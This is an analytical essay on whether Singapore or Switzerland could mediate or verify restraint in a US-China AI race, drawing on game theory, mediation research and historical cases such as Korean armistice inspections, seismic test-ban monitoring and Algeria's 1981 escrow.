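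A winner-take-all finish breaks this arrangement. If both governments knew which month the race would end, neither would have future cooperation to lose in that month, so both would race. Knowing this, they would have no cooperation to protect in the month before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month, back to the present.

An unknown finishing date is less damaging only if cheating doesn't bring the finish forward, and in an AI race it would. Suppose a secret programme could produce a decisive lead in eight months and inspectors needed ten months to find it. The cheater would never be penalised and would get 5 in every period instead of 4. Even a patient rival would then gain by cheating, so inspectors would have to be able to find the programme before it produced the lead.

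Because the United States is ahead, an American programme that secretly continued would start closer to a decisive lead than a Chinese one. To feel equally safe, China would need to detect a violation sooner than the United States would. If a mediator proposed the same inspection schedule for both countries, Beijing might consider it unfair, but Washington would resist more frequent checks on American sites.

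Inspectors from a third state could shorten the delay in detecting cheating. They would not need the power to punish a cheater, because the other side would do that by resuming the race. But both powers would have to grant them access, and a government that planned to cheat would have good reason to argue for slow inspection procedures.

### Rewards and penalties from outside

A government that would rather win the AI race than share the lead will hold back only if someone changes what it stands to gain or lose by racing, or at least what it believes it stands to gain or lose.

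*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) models developers who compete for a large prize and choose between working safely and cutting corners. Unsafe developers move faster but risk a disaster that destroys their gains. Over time, developers copy whichever approach has done better. The researchers then added penalties that slow unsafe developers and rewards that speed up safe ones.

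Penalties could make the race safer, but where the danger was low they could also hold back useful innovation, which the researchers call over-regulation. In several scenarios, rewards led developers to choose safety and also sped up development. That is encouraging for a state such as Singapore, which cannot impose sanctions but could offer tested companies quicker approval in its own market. But speeding up safe developers is of little use if the concern is that even careful companies are moving too fast for safety research to keep up.

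The reward would also be too small. Like a coalition's penalty, it would have to exceed 1 in the prisoner's dilemma, which is over a quarter of the value of joint restraint. Quicker access to a market of six million people is worth far less than that to the United States or China. The model also describes many developers who copy successful strategies rather than two governments with armies, so it is a better guide to how companies might respond than to whether the US government would accept a limit.

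### What studies of past mediation found

Mediation is common and is often associated with better results. Third parties mediated 30 per cent of international crises between 1918 and 1996, according to a count cited by Fey and Ramsay. In research on civil wars cited by Kydd, Barbara Walter found that governments and rebels were 39 per cent more likely to bargain successfully when they had a mediator. Such comparisons can understate the effect of mediation if mediators get the hardest disputes, or overstate it if they get disputes whose parties already want to settle.

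Burcu Savun's *Information, Bias, and Mediation Success* (2008) tried to allow for this by estimating both whether mediation happened and whether it worked. Savun studied mediation in international conflicts between 1945 and 1995. To measure how much a mediator knew independently, she used its embassies in the disputing countries, its trade with them and its alliances. Fey and Ramsay report her estimates:

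| Mediator's independent information | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 1.4% |
| Low | 6.0% |
| Medium | 18.2% |
| High | 39.7% |

This large difference supports the theory that a mediator needs knowledge of its own. A study of peace agreements in civil wars from 1989 to 2005, *Third Party Knowledge and Success in Civil War Mediation* (2020), similarly found that diplomatic knowledge of the parties mattered significantly. But embassies, trade and alliances also give a state influence, so some of the effect that Savun attributes to information may come from leverage.

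Fey and Ramsay tested their own theory on data from 688 disputes between 1937 and 1984. Carrying messages, without any earlier fact-finding by outsiders, had no statistically significant effect on whether a dispute ended. Arbitrating or bringing about negotiations roughly doubled the odds that a dispute would end, and help with communication, which in these data includes providing a meeting place, nearly tripled them.

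The estimate for message-carrying is an increase of about half in the odds, but the margin of error runs from a fall of 40 per cent to more than a threefold rise, so the data are compatible with no effect or quite a large one. The figure for communication is more encouraging for Switzerland, whose role in the 2025 tariff talks was mostly of this kind, though rivals who accept a venue are probably more willing to settle in the first place.

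An experiment with 212 students at the University of Maryland avoided that difficulty because the researchers decided who got a mediator. Pairs of students played Ecuador and Peru in a border crisis. Some had no mediator, some had one who could only pass messages, and others had one who could also offer aid or impose sanctions. According to Fey and Ramsay, both kinds of mediator made agreement more likely, but only the kind with aid and sanctions improved the players' average result or shortened the crisis. The mediators who only passed messages had no private information, so their effect on agreement fits poorly with Fey and Ramsay's theory. It suggests that a go-between sometimes gives real people help that perfectly rational players would not need.

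Researchers disagree about whether mediators should be impartial. In *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management* (2006), Robert Rauchhaus found that impartial mediators generally did better than biased ones, and that mediation aimed at missing information worked better than coercion. Savun, however, found that biased mediators were more likely to succeed. Part of the difference comes from definitions. *Bias and balance in civil war mediation* explains that Savun distinguishes absolute bias, which considers a mediator's ties with only one side, from relative bias, which considers its ties with both. A state with close ties to both powers would be biased in the absolute sense but fairly balanced in the relative one, and would also know a lot about each power.

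Lee (2013), in *Mediator Impartiality and Mediator Interest*, found that the chance of success depended on a mediating state's combined level of impartiality and interest in the dispute, not on either quality alone. This is close to Kydd's picture of a mediator who cares about the outcome without favouring one side.

An agreement also has to last. Isak Svensson's *Who Brings Which Peace?* (2009) examined peace agreements in civil wars between 1989 and 2004. He argues that neutral mediators, who mainly want the fighting to stop, tend to rush agreements, which lowers their quality, while biased mediators insist on terms that protect the side they favor. In his data, biased mediation more often produced power-sharing, security guarantees from outsiders and provisions for justice, all of which scholars generally associate with a more durable peace.

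Kyle Beardsley's *Agreement without Peace?* (2008) found that mediation in crises between states made a return to conflict less likely in the short term but often more likely later. The pattern was clearest when the mediator had used leverage. Threats and inducements can produce a bargain that suits the parties only while the outsider keeps up the pressure. A slowdown forced by a coalition may therefore not last once the coalition turns its attention elsewhere. A mediator without power has a small advantage here, since any agreement it helps to arrange must already suit both sides.

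A mediator's power may matter most before there is any agreement. Danneman's *Committing to Bargain* examines civil wars that states mediated between 1945 and 1999, focusing on the fear that one side will take advantage of the talks. Rivals were more likely to start talks and reach bargains when the mediator was able and willing to enforce their understanding that they were there to negotiate. An AI race creates the same fear because either side can keep developing its systems during the talks. A Swiss chair could ask both sides to freeze their largest training runs during negotiations but could not make them do it.

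### How far wars resemble an AI race

Two armies at war suffer losses every day, which gives both governments a reason to stop, whereas AI companies earn money and attract investment while they race. A mediator in a war can also see whether the shooting has stopped, but a mediator in an AI race would need inspectors to find out whether anyone had slowed down. Both differences suggest that mediators would succeed less often in AI races than they have in wars.

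Many of the successful mediators with leverage were also much stronger than the countries they mediated between. No state has that advantage over the United States and China together. The finding about independent knowledge applies better to AI races, because it does not depend on the mediator's strength and the theory predicts it for any dispute in which the parties have reasons to mislead each other.

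None of these studies can show which game Washington and Beijing are playing. The best evidence would be how one government responded to restraint by the other. If the United States slowed down in a way that China could confirm, and China then slowed down too, that would suggest Beijing was playing the assurance game. If China sped up instead, the prisoner's dilemma would fit better. Testing this on one narrow subject, such as AI agents that copy themselves between computers, would require less sacrifice than a general pause, but a good result might not apply to military systems.

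Refusing inspections is harder to interpret, because a government that wants to race will refuse, but so will one that wants restraint and fears spies. A refusal would reveal more if the offer included an information barrier that both sides' engineers had tested, since the fear of spies would then be a weaker excuse. The terms each government fought for would also help show its motives. One that mainly feared being cheated would ask for early warning and frequent checks, while one that mainly wanted to win would ask for exemptions and an easy way to withdraw.

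The two governments may also respond differently to reassurance. If Beijing would hold back once it were reassured but Washington would race regardless, an honest mediator would have to tell Beijing so, and the race would continue.

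## What neutral and small states achieved between Cold War and nuclear rivals

The United States and China have accepted Swiss inspectors before. When the fighting in Korea stopped in July 1953, Chinese forces and the American-led United Nations Command agreed that officers from Switzerland and three other countries would check whether either side was bringing in more weapons. The inspections lasted less than three years. Since then, small and neutral states have also helped free hostages, design the monitoring for a nuclear test ban and start secret talks with Iran. Their success depended mostly on what the rivals wanted and on what the outside state could see, hold or offer.

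### Inspectors in Korea

The Korean armistice allowed each side to replace a worn-out tank or aircraft with one of the same type, but not to add more. A Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission was responsible for checking this. The UN Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland as members, while North Korea and China nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia, both Soviet allies. According to *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (Jonsson, 2006), "neutral" meant only that a country's troops had not fought in Korea. Ten of the commission's inspection teams watched the ten places, five on each side, where troops and weapons could legally enter. Ten mobile teams could investigate reported violations elsewhere.

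In the North, the teams had to give two hours' notice, could check only the trains that North Korean officials told them about, and could not see original documents. At one station they checked about four trains a week, and the loads always matched the official figures exactly. Sven Grafström, who led the Swedish delegation, went with about 30 people to inspect another station and found boxes of apples.

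The mobile teams did little better. In October 1953 the UN Command said North Korea had smuggled in jet fighters inside transport containers, and asked for an inspection of the airfield. The Polish and Czechoslovak members delayed it. When a team finally went, it searched the airfield but not the surrounding area, and found no containers. The Swiss member asked to see the base's flight log, but the commander refused. The four countries then failed to agree on a report, and because each side had nominated two members, the commission had nobody to break a tie.

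The South also obstructed inspections, and from April 1954 it imposed restrictions similar to the North's. Grafström had already found the UN Command notoriously careless with its reports. But by its own count, the Command submitted 1,969 reports on combat material, while the North submitted 162, none of which mentioned aircraft.

Fred Iklé, an American strategist, later called the commission "worse than useless" to the United States, because it could not stop the North from rearming but did inhibit an American response. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player's worst outcome is to hold back while the rival races. The complaint was partly self-serving, since the United States also wanted to bring newer weapons into South Korea. Still, inspectors who cannot see violations can be worse than none if only one side feels bound by the agreement they are supposed to enforce.

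On 31 May 1956 the UN Command announced it was suspending inspections in the South. The Communist side offered to accept a temporary withdrawal if it could still send teams south occasionally, but the Command refused, according to a newspaper report of the time, *Expulsion in Korea*. On 9 June the Swiss delegation shrank from 96 people to 14. A year later the Command also suspended the ban on new weapons, soon after Washington announced that it would bring atomic warheads to South Korea.

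Grafström thought effective control would have taken at least a hundred inspection sites on each side instead of five. With only five, the chance of catching a shipment was close to zero rather than 5 per cent, because a smuggler could use the other 95. AI inspectors would have the same problem if they checked only the data centres a government had declared.

Sweden and Switzerland thought the commission had become pointless, but they refused to leave under American pressure because doing so would have damaged their relations with China and the Soviet Union. Once the commission no longer hindered rearmament, South Korea came to value it as a symbol that the armistice was still in force, as the North already did. It still exists, with five Swedish and five Swiss officers stationed permanently in Korea, according to the Swedish Armed Forces' *South Korea, NNSC*. Dodis, a research centre that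 publishes Swiss diplomatic documents, describes the mission as a showpiece of Switzerland's good offices, even though all its control work stopped in 1956. Jonsson believes that the commission's presence has helped to keep the peace, but this is hard to test because American troops have been in South Korea throughout.

### Seismologists who started before the treaty

Sweden had much more success with nuclear tests, largely because its scientists could detect them from home. Underground explosions and earthquakes both send waves through the earth, and in the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how often inspectors would have to visit a site to tell them apart. At a conference of experts in Geneva in 1958, the British proposed a network of 160 to 170 monitoring posts. With that network, about a tenth of the earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion would still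 have looked suspicious. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) reports that the Soviets thought this meant 20 inspections a year and the Americans 100. The network was never built, and the 1963 test-ban treaty left underground tests legal.

Governments had reasons to distort the science. The US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that instruments had detected its 1957 Rainier test, the first fully contained underground explosion, no more than 400 kilometres away. After scientists protested, it changed the figure to 3,700 kilometres. A network that could detect tests only within 400 kilometres would have needed far more stations on Soviet soil, so the mistake made a ban look much less practical than it was.

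In 1973 two researchers at Sweden's defence research institute, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, decided that occasional meetings of experts would never produce a working system. Sweden proposed a permanent group, and in July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to describe the stations, communications and data centres that a global network would need. The group did not have to decide whether anyone should stop nuclear testing, so American and Soviet scientists could take part while their governments disagreed. Swedes chaired it from the start, and a Chinese expert was attending by 1986.

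The group planned for each station to send a short summary of every event, including when the waves arrived and how strong they were. Other countries could then ask for the full recording of any event that looked suspicious. This resembles the plan to deposit hashes of AI training records and examine only a sample of the records.

The scientists tested their ideas in global trials that began in 1984, 1991 and 1995. In the first, stations sent mainly summaries, mostly over the telegraph links that weather services used. In the second, they also exchanged full recordings, and experimental centres in Moscow, Stockholm, Canberra and Arlington, Virginia, analysed the data. When governments began negotiating a comprehensive test ban in 1994, the group had been working on monitoring for almost 18 years. The negotiators finished the treaty in 1996 and based its seismic network on the group's work.

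Twenty stations in the test-ban treaty's monitoring network detected North Korea's 2006 nuclear test, when only 60 per cent of the full system was ready, according to a comment by Tibor Tóth, then head of the treaty's preparatory organisation, in Johnson (2009), *Unfinished Business*. The treaty has never come into force, and the United States and China have signed but not ratified it.

Johnson gives a crucial role in the ban to the decisions of Russia, France and the United States to stop testing in 1991 and 1992. In the American case, Congress forced the pause on a reluctant President George H. W. Bush. The Swedish group made the treaty quicker to write and harder to dismiss as unverifiable, but it couldn't make the nuclear powers want one.

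### An offer to monitor the test sites

In October 1985 the leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania asked Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev to stop nuclear tests for a year. They also offered to help arrange third-party verification if that was the obstacle, according to the Soviet news agency Tass, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1985). The Soviet Union had already stopped testing that August, but the United States had not.

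The Six followed up with a detailed plan in August 1986, printed in the United Nations' *Lettre datée du 14 août 1986, adressée au Secrétaire général* (1986). They proposed to:

- put five to eight portable stations around each of the three test sites then in use, in Nevada, Kazakhstan and the Soviet Arctic;
- place their own observers at 20 to 30 existing stations in each country, to confirm that staff used the instruments properly and reported everything;
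- help to inspect large chemical explosions, which might look like nuclear tests.

The full scheme would have required 15 to 24 new stations and observers at 40 to 60 existing ones, initially for one year. The Six expected the stations at the test sites to detect explosions of a few kilotons, or even a few tonnes.

Britain's government doubted that the help on offer would make a pause verifiable, although it told Parliament that third parties could have a role in a permanent ban (Hansard (1985)). The United States had a more basic objection. It wanted to go on testing, and Swedish or Mexican observers would not have changed that. In April 1986, Reagan invited Soviet scientists to Nevada to examine CORRTEX, an American system for measuring the size of an explosion, and to monitor an American test. He was offering direct cooperation to enforce existing limits on the size of tests, not to end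 testing.

Meanwhile a private American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), got the access that the Six wanted. It signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences in May 1986. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported that by mid-July the group's seismologists had set up instruments near the test site in Kazakhstan. The first 18 months would cost an estimated $1.2 million, none of it from governments, according to Peace Magazine's *Disarmament Campaigns*.

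The project still needed official permission. Soviet leaders formally backed it on 9 July, in the CPSU Central Committee's *On building seismic stations* (1986). The Reagan administration opposed it, but supporters in the State Department helped the scientists travel. The NRDC had no neutral status, but it benefited from Gorbachev's wish to show that inspections were possible. The NRDC also asked for much less than the Six did.

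The scientists set off chemical explosions of 10 to 20 tonnes and compared them with a small earthquake. They showed that nearby stations could detect a one-kiloton test even if it was set off in a large cavity to muffle it. In August 1986 the US House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest tests for a year, and the NRDC says the project was part of the reason. The measure did not become law, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, after the first American test of the year.

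The stations did change the argument, however. According to Johnson, the American weapons laboratories could no longer rely on the claim that a ban was impossible to verify, so they argued more often that they needed tests to keep old warheads safe and reliable. A successful trial of AI verification might likewise remove a government's main technical excuse for refusing an agreement.

### A rehearsal by Britain and Norway

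In 2007, Britain and Norway began studying how a country without nuclear weapons could help check that another country had dismantled a warhead. The Norwegians had to be sure the warhead was real without learning how to make one, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers from helping other countries get the bomb. So the two countries built an information barrier, a closed box that shows an inspector only a green or red light.

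In their first big exercise, held in Norway in 2009, Norway and Britain swapped roles. The Norwegians played a nuclear power and the British played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the material in the warhead, so neither team had real secrets to protect and both could discuss everything that went wrong. They held a second exercise in Britain the following year to practise letting inspectors into a sensitive site.

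The exercises between Britain and Norway are good evidence that a small country can help design an inspection, not just supply guards for it. They are weak evidence about what would happen between rivals, because Britain and Norway are NATO allies, nobody dismantled a real warhead, and neither side had anything to gain by cheating.

### Algeria's escrow account

Algeria's mediation between the United States and Iran was the clearest success. By November 1980, Iran had held 52 Americans for a year, and the United States had frozen about $12 billion of Iranian assets. Iran wanted the money, especially after Iraq invaded in September, but its leaders refused to negotiate directly with the Americans. Neither side would go first, because if the United States paid, Iran could keep the hostages, and if Iran freed them, the United States could keep the money.

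Algerian diplomats carried proposals between Tehran and Washington and explained to each side what the other could accept. They were hardly neutral in spirit. Algeria had won its independence in a revolutionary war and represented Iran's interests in Washington, so Iran's new rulers were more inclined to believe it. This fits Kydd's argument that governments more readily accept unwelcome news from a mediator who sympathises with them. The team also included the head of Algeria's central bank, which mattered because most of the remaining problems were about banking.

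The solution was an escrow account, in which an outsider holds money until someone has met a condition. It worked in four steps:

1. The United States moved almost $8 billion of Iran's money to the Bank of England, into an account in the name of Algeria's central bank.
2. Iran could see that the money had left American control, but it could not yet spend any of it.
3. The hostages left Iran on Algerian aircraft.
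4. Algeria certified that they had left, and the Bank of England released the money.

About $3.7 billion went straight to repaying Iran's loans from groups of banks, $1.4 billion stayed in the account to cover disputed debts, and Iran received about $2.9 billion. Iran released the hostages on 20 January 1981, about 11 weeks after its parliament set its conditions.

Algeria had to certify only one fact, which both sides could see for themselves. Neither had to trust the other's promises, and Algeria would have ruined its reputation by lying. Algeria also made agreement easier by issuing declarations that each government accepted separately, so the two enemies signed no joint document.

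The accords also created a tribunal in The Hague to settle claims between the two countries. Each government appointed three of its nine members, and those six were to choose three more from other countries. This gave the neutral members the deciding votes when the two sides disagreed, a tiebreaker that the commission in Korea lacked. The tribunal settled several thousand cases, although relations between the two governments stayed hostile.

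### Two attempts to broker a deal with Iran

Brazil and Turkey also tried, and failed, to resolve a dispute with Iran by having its uranium held abroad. In October 2009 the United States and its partners proposed that Iran send 1,200 kilograms of low-enriched uranium abroad in exchange for fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. That was roughly three-quarters of Iran's stock, and the remainder would have been too little for a bomb. Iran agreed in principle but then backed out.

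In May 2010 Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, and Turkey's prime minister, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, persuaded Iran to send the same 1,200 kilograms of low-enriched uranium to Turkey in exchange for reactor fuel. Turkey would store the uranium, and Iran would still own it until the fuel arrived. The two leaders thought they had what Washington wanted, because President Obama had described such a transfer favourably in a letter to Lula a few weeks earlier.

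But by then Iran had about 2,400 kilograms. The deal would have left it with about half, which might have been enough for a bomb if enriched further. The original proposal would have left about 400 kilograms, and to match that, Iran would have had to send 2,000. Iran had also begun enriching some uranium to nearly 20 per cent, much closer to weapons grade, and the declaration did not require it to stop. The day after the announcement, the United States said it had agreed on draft sanctions with Russia, China and the other permanent members of the Security Council. The council adopted new sanctions in June, with Brazil and Turkey voting against.

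The mediators had some reason to feel misled, but their deal was seriously flawed because they negotiated with only one of the two sides and used a quantity that had gone out of date in seven months. As AI training becomes more efficient, a limit on it could go out of date just as quickly.

Oman did better two years later with a smaller role. Its ruler, Sultan Qaboos, had close military ties with the United States and friendly relations with Iran. Oman had also helped free three American hikers from an Iranian prison, so officials in Washington knew its contacts could get results. American and Iranian officials met secretly in Oman in July 2012, and more senior officials met there in March 2013. The talks became more serious after Iranians elected a new president, Hassan Rouhani, that June.

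Secrecy mattered because hardliners in the United States and Iran might have stopped the talks before they produced anything. The Americans used the Omani channel to suggest that Iran could keep a small enrichment programme under strict limits, an idea that would have caused an outcry in Washington if it had leaked during the talks. In November 2013 Iran and six powers announced an interim deal in Geneva. Oman did not write the terms, and the IAEA was responsible for verifying compliance.

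The interim deal limited what either side could lose. Iran received $4.2 billion of its frozen oil revenue in eight instalments over six months. The largest was $550 million, which was the most Iran could have gained by taking a payment and then cheating before the rest stopped. The full agreement followed in 2015. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the United States left it in 2018 and that Iran at first kept to the limits. Oman could help start the bargain but had no means of making the United States keep to it.

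### Drafting at Helsinki

In the 1970s a group of neutral and non-aligned countries helped write an agreement between the two Cold War blocs at the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe. The conference brought together 35 states, including the United States, the Soviet Union and almost all of Europe. The Soviet government wanted the others to recognise Europe's post-war borders, while Western governments wanted commitments on human rights, freer travel between East and West, and advance notice of large military exercises.

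Finland hosted the preparatory talks from November 1972. The Swiss suggested sorting the proposals into "baskets", which made it easier to trade concessions on one subject for concessions on another. Diplomats from Austria, Finland, Sweden, Switzerland, Yugoslavia and other states outside the alliances chaired informal meetings and drafted compromises when the blocs could not agree. The leaders signed the Helsinki Final Act in August 1975.

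The group was most useful when relations were at their worst. At a follow-up conference in Madrid, it presented a complete draft agreement in December 1981, just after Poland's communist government had imposed martial law. Western governments would not sign anything under those conditions, so the neutral states proposed a long recess to keep the conference from collapsing. The delegates returned in November 1982 and finished in September 1983, working from the group's draft.

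Unlike Algeria or Oman, these countries were full members of the conference, and every decision needed consensus, so they had a right to speak and a veto. But the veto also let one country delay all the others. Malta held up the end of the Madrid conference for weeks to press its concerns about the Mediterranean.

Madrid led to another conference in Stockholm, where in 1986 the members agreed to give 42 days' notice of large military exercises and to accept inspections they could not refuse. NATO countries had wanted inspectors to use aircraft from neutral states, but dropped the idea when Moscow resisted. Once the blocs had agreed to inspections, they saw little need for neutral help with them. None of these agreements made either superpower give up a weapon. Much of the progress in Stockholm came from the change of leader in Moscow.

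### A fax machine and a hotel

Switzerland represents the United States in Iran as a protecting power, a modest but steady role that it also filled in Cuba from 1961 to 2015. Most of the work is consular, such as visiting prisoners, but it also gives the two governments a way to communicate in an emergency.

Switzerland carried messages between the United States and Iran in January 2020, after an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad. Within hours, the Swiss embassy in Tehran received an American message over a secure fax line, and the ambassador took it to the Iranian foreign ministry. Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, killing nobody, and then told Washington that it did not plan to go further. The channel was fast and private, and each side could be sure the other had really sent the message. But it worked because neither government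 wanted a war, and forty years of Swiss messages had not settled their dispute.

Singapore's best-known effort shows how little a host can achieve by providing only a venue. South Korean officials, not Singaporeans, carried the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un's invitation to Donald Trump, and both leaders wanted the summit. They met at a hotel on Sentosa island on 12 June 2018. Singapore suited them because it had diplomatic relations with both countries and could guarantee security. Its government spent about 16 million Singapore dollars, and the meeting went smoothly.

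The two leaders signed a short statement in which North Korea promised to work towards "complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula". The statement did not define the phrase, set a deadline or mention inspections. Washington took the phrase to mean that the North would give up its nuclear weapons, but Pyongyang had long used it to include an end to the American military threat. Their next summit, in Hanoi in February 2019, ended early without an agreement, and North Korea kept its nuclear weapons. A mediator who helped draft the statement could have asked what the phrase meant, though the two leaders might then not have signed.

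### Conditions that recur

| Case | Did both rivals want a result? | What the outsider had | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean inspections | Only until they wanted to rearm | Inspectors without free access | Collapse within three years |
| Group of Scientific Experts | Yes for the science, not yet for a ban | Its own seismologists and instruments | Monitoring ready for the 1996 treaty |
| Six-Nation Initiative | Moscow did, Washington didn't | Experts and observers | Superpowers did not take up the offer |
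| Britain and Norway | Yes, but they were allies | A jointly built device | A rehearsal |
| Algeria | Yes | The escrow account | Hostages freed |
| Brazil and Turkey | Tehran did, Washington didn't | An offer to store uranium | Rejected by Washington |
| Oman | Yes | Good relations with both, and secrecy | Helped to start the talks behind the interim deal |
| Helsinki group | Yes, on different subjects | Votes and compromise drafts | Final Act, later notice of exercises |
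| Swiss channel in 2020 | Yes, to avoid war | A secure line | Helped to calm the crisis |
| Singapore in 2018 | Yes for a summit, less clearly for a deal | A venue | A vague statement |

The consent of both sides matters most. Every clear success had it, and two offers failed because a government turned them down. Consent also has to cover the inspectors' daily work. In Korea, both sides signed a detailed agreement, then took away its value by limiting what the inspectors could see.

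A narrow task usually helped. Algeria had to confirm that some aircraft had left, and the seismologists had to design a network. The Helsinki talks were the exception. They covered everything from borders to family visits, but took almost three years to produce a document that was not legally binding.

Several of the outside states had also prepared before they were needed. Swedish scientists were studying seismic monitoring years before the group first met, and Oman had already brought prisoners home. Brazil and Turkey, by contrast, had not mediated in Iran's nuclear dispute before. Holding something valuable was decisive for Algeria, but most of the other successes didn't involve custody. Custody seems to matter when two sides have to exchange things and neither will go first.

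Both rivals had a particular reason to rely on each of the successful states. Formal neutrality was not something these states shared. Algeria leaned towards Iran and Oman was friendly with both sides, while the Swiss in Korea were formally neutral and could do nothing. Ten well-known cases can't prove this pattern, because quiet failures rarely become famous and governments that were ready to settle may have found it easier to accept help.

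The successful cases also offer little precedent for AI races. No small state persuaded two leading powers to slow down a technology that both still wanted. Most of the cases involved either a superpower dealing with a much weaker country or rivals agreeing on statements and warnings.

### Where AI differs

Algeria needed 11 weeks, Oman's channel took 16 months from the first meeting to the interim deal, and the seismologists worked for two decades. The American lead in AI is six to nine months, which is enough time for a mediator to broker a simple deal but not for anyone to build a monitoring system from nothing. Having scientists design the checks before governments agree on the limits, as the seismologists did, makes more sense for AI than it did for nuclear tests.

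AI development also gives outsiders less to observe than nuclear testing did. Sweden could detect a Soviet nuclear test from its own territory. A training run produces no shock wave, so an outsider needs access to the building where it takes place. Biological weapons may be a closer comparison. The treaty that bans them has no inspectors, and Wasil and colleagues note that under it a secret Soviet programme went undetected, which defectors later exposed.

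Private companies build most frontier AI, whereas governments controlled the warheads and the uranium. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected one proposal for verifying the biological weapons treaty because of concerns about proprietary information. American AI companies could raise the same objection, with more money at stake. The Algerian accords are a somewhat encouraging precedent, because they also depended on private companies. About a dozen American banks held Iranian deposits, and an argument over their payment instructions delayed the final transfer. But the president ordered the banks to hand over the money and suspended other companies' lawsuits against Iran, and the Supreme Court upheld his power to do so. That ruling does not settle whether a president could use emergency powers to stop a training run.

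The hardest difference to overcome is that an AI model can be copied. Money held in London could not also be in New York, and uranium stored in Turkey could not also be in Iran. An escrow for AI would have to hold something its owner can't copy, such as chips or money, instead of a model.

The instalments in the Iran deal suggest how this might work. Suppose Washington agreed to sell China 80,000 advanced chips in return for limits on its largest training runs. It could send them to a warehouse in Singapore in eight batches of 10,000, and Singapore would release each batch once inspectors confirmed that China was keeping to the limits. If China cheated, it would keep the batches it had received but lose the rest. If Washington stopped supplying chips, China could resume larger runs after giving them up for only a few months.

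Singapore's role would closely resemble Algeria's, but it would have a harder fact to certify. Anyone could see whether the hostages had left Iran, while Singapore would have to certify that China had not carried out a training run somewhere else. The chips Singapore released would also make the next such run easier.

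## Do both powers still accept Singapore and Switzerland as impartial?

A warehouse in Singapore could hold chips for China only if the United States would send them there. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department said exporters would need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore and four other countries, because it feared that companies in those countries would pass them on to China. The day before, Singapore had signed an American-led declaration on protecting AI supply chains. Within a week a Chinese vice-premier was in Singapore to offer closer cooperation on AI.

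Both powers clearly want good relations with Singapore, but neither would necessarily trust what it said in a dispute. Switzerland's reputation for impartiality has suffered, mainly because of its sanctions on Russia.

### Status, conduct and acceptance

People who call a country neutral may mean any of three things:

- Legal neutrality is a status. Switzerland has it and Singapore does not. It keeps a country out of wars but leaves it free to restrict trade.
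- Even-handed conduct means treating both rivals by the same rules, for example by inspecting an American data centre as strictly as a Chinese one.
- Acceptance means that both rivals agree to let the country do a particular job.

The only thing every mediator needs is acceptance by both rivals. Algeria and Oman mediated without neutral status, and Algeria's sympathy for Iran helped it do so. A host needs little more than acceptance, because if one rival stops coming, the talks end and neither side has lost a secret. An inspector also needs a record of even-handed conduct, because its findings will eventually hurt one rival, which will then look for a reason to reject them. Legal neutrality helps mainly by making a country's future behaviour easier to predict.

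Acceptance also depends on the mediator's role. Washington or Beijing could be willing to hold talks in Switzerland and still refuse to let Swiss engineers into its data centres.

### Singapore joins an American coalition

Pax Silica is a US State Department initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Singapore and six other countries signed its declaration at the first summit in December 2025. The declaration is not binding, and Singapore's digital ministry stressed the investment opportunities, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain*.

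The American official in charge, Jacob Helberg, described the purpose in more competitive terms. Shortly before the summit, he called AI "a two-horse race" between the United States and China, though he also wanted a stable relationship with Beijing (Free Malaysia Today's *US moves to deepen minerals supply in AI race with China* (2025)). After the summit, he told reporters that official US policy was "to do whatever it takes to win the AI race" (Mangalorean's *Pax Silica signals US shift from chips to full AI stack*). He has since denied that Pax Silica is meant to fence off a supply chain against China. Workers Make Possible's *Pax Silica*, an activist critique, quotes and disputes that denial, which Beijing also has reason to doubt.

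Singapore went further on 15 November 2026, when it signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. In the text, reprinted with the official announcement in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the signatories reaffirm cooperation on enforcing their "respective policies" to protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control", and propose five working groups, including one on "safe harbors and supply chain security hubs". Helberg said the partners had agreed to treat the security of these technologies as a shared responsibility, according to The Tribune's *India joins US-led declaration to safeguard AI supply chains*.

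The word "respective" lets Singapore cooperate on enforcement without adopting American policy as its own. Two days after the signing, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong repeated that his government was not there to enforce other countries' export controls. Still, a country that belongs to one side's plan for winning a race will find it harder to present itself as an impartial mediator. Wong doesn't seem to want that role. When an interviewer asked in November 2025 whether China had got the better of a trade truce, he said he was "not here to referee" and only wanted the two powers to coexist, according to the transcript in CNA's *In full*.

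### An invitation from Shanghai

China has built a coalition of its own. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Its headquarters is in Shanghai, and its stated aim is to make AI beneficial, safe and fair for all humanity, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Indonesia, Malaysia, Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, all partners of Singapore in ASEAN, joined at the start.

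Singapore was not a founding member of WAICO. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, told Parliament on 9 September that Singapore was considering an invitation to join. She said the decision would depend on WAICO's objectives and how well it fitted Singapore's other commitments, and she discouraged "one-to-one comparisons" between the two coalitions (The Straits Times' *Singapore considering invitation to join China-led AI bloc* (2026)). But Beijing can easily compare them, since Singapore signed up to Pax Silica at its first summit and was still considering WAICO almost two months after its founding.

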